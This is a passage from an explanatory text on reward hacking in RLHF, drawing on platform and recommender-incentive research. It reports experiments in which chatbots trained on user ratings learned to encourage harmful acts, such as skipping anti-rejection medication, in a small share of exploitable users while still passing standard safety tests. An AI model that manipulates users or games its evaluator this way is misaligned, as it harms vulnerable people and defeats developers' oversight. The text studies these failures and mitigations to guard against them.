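The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave positive or negative ratings. After each round, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Besides booking, the settings were therapy-like conversations, political questions and advice about risky actions. In one advice conversation, a transplant patient wondered whether to skip a dose of medication that prevents organ rejection. The trained model encouraged it, and the simulated patient came back to report feeling liberated. The judgement gap is wide in a case like this because the pleasant effect comes before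 the harm.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot had notes on each user's character from earlier conversations. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and to treat the rest properly. In one example, a chef called Mateo said he had yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. The model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him his wife needed to be more submissive when they described him as gullible.

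The formula for the optimal policy explains why 2% is enough. Suppose the reference model encourages harmful behaviour in 5% of its answers, gameable users score that encouragement one point above honest advice, everyone else scores it one point below, and the penalty weight is 0.25.

| What the policy can tell | Harmful answers to gameable users | Harmful answers to others | Harmful answers overall |
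|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Can't tell users apart | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Can tell users apart | 74% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The 74% doesn't depend on the share of gameable users, just as the best policy's answers about chess didn't depend on how many prompts were about chess. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that training had made the model safer. Similarly, in the experiment with 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety data into the training improved these scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

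The users in these experiments were language models told what to like, so the results don't show how many real people are gameable, or that every model would learn to target them. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used the GRPO algorithm to train 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the settings, with half of the users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat the gameable users.

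Whether larger models were safer depended on the setting. The rank correlation between a model's size and this difference in treatment was −0.84 in the therapy setting, but +0.81 for advice about risky actions and +0.72 for political questions. In the therapy setting, the model played a therapist and was told explicitly that some users were vulnerable, whereas in the advice setting it was a general assistant and had to infer from a user's wording that they wanted validation.

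To find out which of these differences mattered, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step. Calling the model a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting only after they also added descriptions of vulnerable users and removed the differences in writing style. They infer that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at picking up subtle signs that a user can be exploited.

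Safety training seems to have protected the larger models in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful there as the smallest chat models. If a model almost never encourages harm, GRPO has few chances to reinforce that behavior. Williams and colleagues' method picks the 10 best-rated conversations out of 160, so one rare harmful success can have more influence.

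A high score didn't require harm, either. Asking the user a question also raised the reward in the therapy and advice settings, and the larger models in the therapy setting often scored well without encouraging anything dangerous. As with the creators, gaming was only one of several ways to satisfy the evaluator. These are correlations across 11 fairly small models and may not hold for much larger ones.

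### Serving some users while exploiting others

Each creator in the game makes one item for everyone, so a creator who aims at a small group gives up most of the audience. If 98% of users would refuse an item, its creator can earn at most 2% of the prize.

A policy can write a different answer for each user, so it doesn't have to give up reward from one group to gain it from another. It can give careful advice to 98% of users and encourage the other 2% to do something dangerous. It makes the content, as a creator does, and also matches it to the person, which is part of a recommender's job.

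The users at risk are different too. In the creators' game, even tolerant users refuse anything that would leave them worse off, so the option to leave protects them. It doesn't protect gameable users, because they approve of the answers that harm them.

Ordinary RLHF gives a policy less opportunity to target people, because the policy usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its response. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then learn only the kinds of gaming that work on annotators on average. Annotators who converse with the model themselves are an exception if they reveal something about who they are. Training on feedback from users whose history the model can see would narrow the averaging gap, since the model could be blunt with users who want that and gentle with the rest. But the model could also use that history to identify which users reward flattery.

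## Committing to a score, retraining it and changing the producer

A developer who finds that a chatbot exploits some of its users can change the score, retrain the reward model or go back to an earlier version of the chatbot. A platform can do the first two, but it can't return its creators to how they behaved a year ago. Research on platforms has therefore concentrated on what the platform itself does, such as which rule it commits to and how fast it learns. In three of the main results, creators serve users badly even though the platform measures quality perfectly.

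### When knowing the true value isn't enough

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study items such as flats on Airbnb. Each item has a fixed value $\mu$, between 0 and 1, to the people who click on it. Its owner writes the description, which determines the share of viewers who click, $s$, and wants as many clicks as possible. The platform gains from clicks on valuable items but loses when the click rate is out of line with the value:

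$$u(s,\mu) = s\mu - \lambda (s-\mu)^2$$

In the paper's example, $\lambda$ is 5, the best item is worth 0.8 and no other item is worth more than 0.7. The platform's ideal click rate for an item worth $\mu$ is $(1 + \frac{1}{2\lambda})\mu$, or 0.88 for the best one. This is slightly above the item's value because a little extra attraction brings in useful clicks.

Suppose the platform knows every item's value and always recommends the best item. Nothing in this rule depends on the click rate, so the owner exaggerates until everyone clicks. The platform's utility per round is then

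$$1 \times 0.8 - 5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.600 \quad\text{instead of}\quad 0.88 \times 0.8 - 5 \times 0.08^2 = 0.672$$

The platform loses 0.072 in every round, about 11% of what it could have had. This figure comes from the paper's formula, although the paper states that the loss is 0.1 or more.

If the platform also knows the click rates, it can recommend whichever item gives it the highest utility. This helps only if the best item has a close competitor. A competitor worth 0.7 can give the platform a utility of at most 0.51, so the platform still recommends the best item at a click rate of 1. If the competitor were worth 0.78, it could give the platform 0.64. The owner of the best item would then have to lower its click rate to 0.96, which would cut the platform's loss to 0.033.

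The remedy is a threat of removal. The platform estimates each item's click rate and value, with margins of error that shrink as it collects data. It permanently removes an item once the estimated click rate differs from the ideal one by more than the margins allow. Over 50,000 rounds, an item worth 0.8 with a click rate of 1 would typically last for about 6,600 recommendations and get as many clicks. With a click rate of 0.88, it could get up to 44,000 clicks.

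Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium under this rule, the owner of the best item exaggerates only by an amount that the platform would struggle to detect. The platform's average loss per round therefore falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. They also simulated four owners who adjusted their click rates by trial and error. The owner of the best item ended up close to the ideal rate, while the others exaggerated more because they had fewer recommendations to lose. At first the rule did worse than an ordinary learning algorithm, because it removed so many items that the platform often had to choose at random.

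The original failure doesn't carry over to RLHF, because the developer decides what the policy's reward is. The platform in this model can only choose which item to recommend, and the owner benefits from every click, however much the platform values the description. If the developer knew $s$ and $\mu$, it could use $u$ as the reward, and a policy that maximised $u$ would choose 0.88 without any threat. The problem would return only if the developer added something like clicks to the reward.

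### When the platform learns too slowly

A platform often has to recommend a new video before anyone has watched it, so it relies on the creator's track record. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) shows that standard algorithms for learning from these track records give creators less and less reason to make an effort.

In Hedge, one of these algorithms, a creator's chance of a recommendation grows with the total quality of their past work multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$. The creator gains 1 from each recommendation and loses $p^c$ for effort $p$. Each round is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before.

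Suppose that $c$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.9. Effort of $p$ today raises the chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most $\eta p$. All the later rounds together are worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ times as much as today's, so the effort brings in at most $9\eta p$. It costs $p^2$, so the creator will never choose more than $9\eta$. For other cost exponents, the bound in Theorem 1 is roughly

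$$p \le \left(\eta\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{c-1}}$$

Standard versions of the algorithm lower the learning rate over time, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, because a long record is more informative than one new video. If the rate is exactly $1/\sqrt{t}$, the bound on effort is about $9/\sqrt{t}$.

| Round | Most effort a creator will make |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 |
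| 1,000,000 | 0.009 |

One more video, good or bad, makes little difference to a creator with a long record. Faster learning by the platform might strengthen the incentive to make good videos, but then there may be no equilibrium in which all creators make the same fixed choices.

Hu and colleagues instead have the platform permanently drop anyone whose quality falls below a threshold. The highest threshold that creators will accept is just under $(\delta/P)^{1/c}$, where $P$ is the number of creators. With two creators and the numbers above, this is about 0.67, and the effort to meet it reduces a creator's payoff by 0.45 per round. Skipping the effort once would therefore gain a creator 0.45. Staying is worth $0.5 - 0.45 = 0.05$ in each later round, and after discounting, all the later rounds together are worth nine times that, which is also 0.45. At any higher threshold, a creator would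 do better to skip the effort and be dropped.

With ten creators the threshold falls to 0.3, because each is recommended only a tenth of the time. If one creator had the whole audience, the platform could set the threshold at 0.95. A more sophisticated version of the rule therefore gives creators separate standards and separate audiences. Both versions assume that the platform can see the quality of everyone's work, including work it didn't recommend. In the published version of the paper, Hu and colleagues leave open how to make such threats when the platform learns only from the items it shows.

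None of this applies to ordinary RLHF, where the reward model scores the response the policy has just given, so there is no delay for the policy to discount. RLHF also has a learning rate, but it belongs to the algorithm that trains the policy, and lowering it slows training without changing which policy maximises the objective. An AI agent that planned ahead and got its work through a reputation built up over thousands of jobs would be a closer match.

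### When better content always earns more

Most platforms pay creators more for content that people like more. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, prove that a large class of such payment rules wastes a fixed share of the benefit that users could have had. The rules in this class have two properties:

- They are merit-based. More relevant content earns at least as much as less relevant content, irrelevant content earns nothing, and no creator earns more because a rival has improved.
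- They are monotone. The total that the platform pays out never falls when somebody's content improves.

Payment by views and payment by engagement both qualify.

Suppose ten creators can each cover one of ten subjects, at no cost. Eleven users want the popular subject, nine others each want a different one of the remaining subjects, and every user looks at only one item. If the platform pays by views and all ten creators choose the popular subject, they get 1.1 views each. Moving to a niche would bring in only one view, so they stay, and nine of the 20 users get nothing they want, even though one creator per subject would serve everybody.

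Theorem 1 shows that every rule in the class has this outcome in games of this type. If users look at $K$ items and there are many creators, users get at most $K/(K+1)$ of the best possible welfare. The loss is at least half when users look at one item and at least a sixth when they look at five. Elsewhere the paper puts the loss at $1/K$ or more, but the theorem gives $1/(K+1)$.

Yao and colleagues propose a solution that gives up the second property. Under a backward rewarding mechanism, a creator's reward depends on their rank and on the scores of those ranked below them. When users look at only one item, the simplest version rewards the top creator for their lead over the runner-up and gives everyone else nothing. If two creators cover the popular subject equally well, neither gets anything, so one of them would do better to switch subjects. In the example, each creator ends up covering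 a different subject. The one covering the popular subject gets 11, and those covering niches get 1 each.

With the right settings, a creator who changes their content gains exactly as much as total welfare does. An equilibrium with the best possible welfare then always exists, though some games may also have worse ones.

This result doesn't transfer either, because it depends on several producers sharing one group of users. A policy that answers questions about the popular subject can still answer questions about the other nine. But the idea behind the solution could be useful when a policy gives several answers at once. If a user asks for five gift ideas and the reward model scores each one separately, the policy gets the most reward by suggesting five versions of the highest-scoring idea. Scoring each idea by what it adds to the others would reward variety.

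### What a designer can do to the producer

The threats in the first two models work because creators care about their future income. A policy shaped only by selection wouldn't respond to a threat that the developer never carried out, because the threat would never change any response's score. If the developer did carry it out, it would just be a low score. A model that reasons about its grader might respond to a threat it had read about, but then the developer would be relying on the same kind of reasoning that helps a model game its score.

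Developers don't need threats, because they own the producer and can change it directly.

| What a developer can do to a policy | The nearest thing a platform can do to a creator |
|---|---|
| Discard the latest checkpoint and use an earlier one | Promote the creator's older videos |
| Stop training while the score is still rising | Stop paying for additional views |
| Penalise distance from the reference model | Rank unfamiliar work lower |
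| Average the weights of two versions | Nothing |

A creator can respond to everything in the right-hand column, for example by moving to another platform, but a policy can't avoid being rolled back to an earlier version.

Early stopping doesn't have to be precise. In the earlier example of overoptimisation, the gain in true utility was $d - 0.25d^2$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The gain peaked at 4 nats, but stopping anywhere between 1 and 9 nats would preserve at least three-quarters of it. The developer needs evidence about true utility other than the score, because the score keeps rising even after true utility starts to fall. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after release, but its tests hadn't led it to hold the update back.

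Ownership also has limits. A company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Whether fresh feedback makes robustness unnecessary

Developers can also keep the policy and repair the evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that this may not be enough. It points out that even AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing system, is highly vulnerable to inputs designed to defeat it. Many proposals for aligning AI use helper systems to train or supervise the main one, as RLHF uses a reward model. The essay argues that these proposals will fail if the main system can exploit its helpers.

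A common reply is that a reward model doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. When the policy exploits a flaw, the resulting answers appear in the next batch that people compare. People rate those answers lower, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about the kinds of answers the current policy gives. On this view, a less robust reward model just needs more human feedback, and the amount needed should fall as models get better at learning from few examples.

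The amount of extra feedback needed depends on how well corrections generalise. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that use any of the roughly one million combinations of 20 stylistic tricks. If raters had to correct each combination separately, retraining would never catch up with the policy. If marking down a trick once lowered its score in every combination, 20 corrections would be enough. Current models presumably fall somewhere in between. Experiments that train models on attacks aren't very encouraging, because the models become harder to fool but new attacks still work.

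The reply also assumes that raters notice the flaw. Fresh feedback narrows the prediction gap but does not narrow the judgement gap. The students who approved faulty programs in the study by Wen and colleagues would have approved them again in the next round, so retraining would have made the reward model better at predicting their mistakes.

By the time anyone corrects a flaw in the reward model, training has already rewarded the policy for exploiting it. Later training may remove the habit, or it may teach the policy to exploit flaws that are harder to see. One precaution, available only to someone who owns the producer, is to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint whenever the reward model changes and retrain it with the improved scores. If the developer repeats this until people are satisfied with the results, the final policy will never have been rewarded for the behaviour they rejected.

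### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several ways of repeating the cycle. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

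Retraining helped a lot. In the first round, gold scores collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference model, eventually falling below zero. In the fourth round, they stayed positive at that distance with every method the researchers tried for combining the data. Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked best, but using only the newest 1,000 was still much better than stopping after one round, so the benefit came partly from fresh data and not just more data.

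The choice of where to start the policy in each round mattered at least as much.

| Starting point for each round | What happened over the four rounds |
|---|---|
| The reference model | Gold scores improved every round and ended up highest |
| A mixture of old and new weights | Average scores improved steadily but didn't catch up, and some runs never recovered |
| The previous round's policy | The policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score never got above zero in rounds three and four |

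The last row is evidence against the view that fresh feedback makes robustness unnecessary. The policy couldn't recover, even though a policy that was reset to the reference model each round, and trained on comparisons combined in the same way, kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which left so little variety in the policy's responses that later rounds could do little to improve it. As earlier calculations showed, an algorithm can reinforce only the responses it samples.

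A lack of variety also affects the data for the next reward model. If only 1% of the policy's answers contain frank criticism, about 20 of 1,000 pairs will include such an answer, which may be enough to learn whether people like it. If the share falls to 0.01%, probably none will. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader when developers retrain in this way, and here the policy's current answers determine what the reward model can learn. Keeping the old comparisons reduces this problem, because earlier policies gave more varied answers.

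Resetting the policy and keeping all the data still didn't eliminate overoptimisation. Gains became small after the third round, and a gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores remained after the fourth. In every round, the whole distributions of the two scores also grew further apart again once the policy had moved well beyond the responses in the training data.

The experiment used small models and a very weak KL penalty, so it is hard to know how many rounds a commercial system would need. The gold model's judgements were also consistent and counted as correct by definition. The experiment shows how well retraining can close the prediction gap under those conditions, but it provides no evidence about raters who make mistakes.

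### Exaggerating the score

The developer can also improve how it uses the reward model's output. Wang and colleagues treat the designer as the leader in a Stackelberg game and work out which scores it should announce if all scores must lie between 0 and some maximum $B$. The designer should give $B$ to every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. Only responses exactly at the threshold can receive a score in between. For each prompt, the threshold is the average utility that the resulting policy delivers.

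Suppose half of the reference model's responses to a prompt are poor (utility 0) and the rest are either decent (utility 1) or excellent (utility 2). The maximum score is 3 and the penalty weight is 1.

| Share of excellent responses in the reference model | Utility with honest scores (0, 1, 2) | Utility with stretched scores (0, 1.5, 3) | Utility with the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.52 |
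| 1% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the threshold rule gives full marks only to excellent responses. In the second, excellent responses are too rare for the policy to produce often enough, so the rule also gives full marks to decent ones.

The gain depends on what the designer has to limit. In the first row, the threshold rule moves the policy 1.00 nats from the reference model. Honest scores with a penalty weight of 0.47 would move it equally far and give a higher utility, 1.59. In general, no scoring rule can beat honest scores at the same distance, because the KL-regularised optimum already maximises the scored quantity for that distance. In the earlier political example, announcing scores of 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2 has the same effect as cutting the penalty weight to a third.

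A limit on scores is still useful if the reward model makes large errors. If it mistakenly gave a nonsensical answer a score of 10, the honest rule would make that answer thousands of times more common relative to a poor one, while the threshold rule would treat it like any other good response. But smaller errors can matter more under the threshold rule, because they can move a response's score from 0 to 3. Wang and colleagues introduce a relaxed version because the exact optimum can be too restrictive.

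They tested their method on systems that use a reward model to steer a language model while it writes, without retraining it. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons against each alternative, averaged across the test settings. This is probably a real improvement, but it's hard to tell how large, because two equally good methods would both score above 50% if the judge declared any ties, and more ties would raise both scores.

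### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the score is wrong in some unknown way. The developer knows only that the score has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour. Many reward functions fit this description, and the method trains the policy to do as well as it can under whichever of them would be worst for it.

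The researchers found an exact formula for the worst case, so they don't have to search for it. If the score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the trained policy's average score is $m$, the true improvement is at least

$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance from the reference policy, which grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy makes rare behaviour common. The first term is the improvement that the correlation would lead one to expect. The second is how much of it an unlucky choice of reward function could take away.

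If the score follows a normal distribution and training shifts its average by $m$ standard deviations without changing its spread, as in the earlier example of overoptimisation, then $\chi^2$ is $e^{m^2} - 1$.

| Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Guaranteed gain if $\rho = 0.9$ | Guaranteed gain if $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.23 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.26 | −1.41 |
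| 2 | 2 | −1.27 | −5.10 |

The guarantee rises and then falls, much like the measured curves for overoptimisation, but it can be extremely cautious. In the earlier example, where the score and the true utility had a correlation of 0.67, a developer who stopped when the guarantee was highest would stop at about 0.16 nats, with a true gain of 0.36 out of a possible 1.

The guarantee also applies only to answers that the reference policy sometimes gives. A correlation measured on ordinary answers provides no information about the score of an answer that the reference policy would never give. If the trained policy could give such answers, the worst case would have no lower limit.

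The researchers tested the method in five environments prone to reward hacking. Its worst-case results were consistently better than those of ORPO, an existing method that relies on a single score and penalises distance from the reference policy. This was expected, since the new method trains for the worst case. More usefully, its average reward was also higher and varied less across a wide range of correlations between the score and the true reward.

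A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It identifies the weights that would do the most damage, which could help a developer decide what to ask raters about next.

### Asking after the consequences

Reshaping a score or preparing for errors in it can't fix a mistake that most raters share. If people like an answer because they don't yet know it's wrong, it may be better to ask them to rate it after they have acted on it.

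Suppose a shop's chatbot doesn't know whether a television has a feature that only 30% of televisions have. It can say yes or admit that it isn't sure. A customer who rates the answer immediately gives the confident yes a score of 1 and the honest answer 0.4. A customer who rates it after setting up the television still gives the honest answer 0.4, but gives the yes 1 if it was true and −1 if it wasn't, for an average of −0.4.

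| When the customer gives the rating | Score for "yes" | Score for the honest answer | How often the policy says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 0.4 | 92% |
| After using the television | −0.4 | 0.4 | 4% |

The last column assumes a penalty weight of 0.25 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time. The two rows differ only in timing. In both, the rater has the same tastes and the reward model predicts the ratings perfectly.

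Kleine Buening and colleagues' model of platforms also separates the click from the value the viewer gets afterwards. A platform can often observe both within minutes, but the consequences of a chatbot's response may take months and happen somewhere the developer can't see. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a method from 2025, avoids the wait by simulating plausible consequences and collecting feedback after showing them to evaluators.

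This shifts part of the problem to the simulator. In the television example, the simulator needs only the product's specifications. For the transplant patient who wanted to skip a dose, it would have to predict medical harm that the patient might not notice for weeks. If the simulation stopped at the end of the first day, when the patient felt liberated, the rating would be just as misleading as an immediate one.
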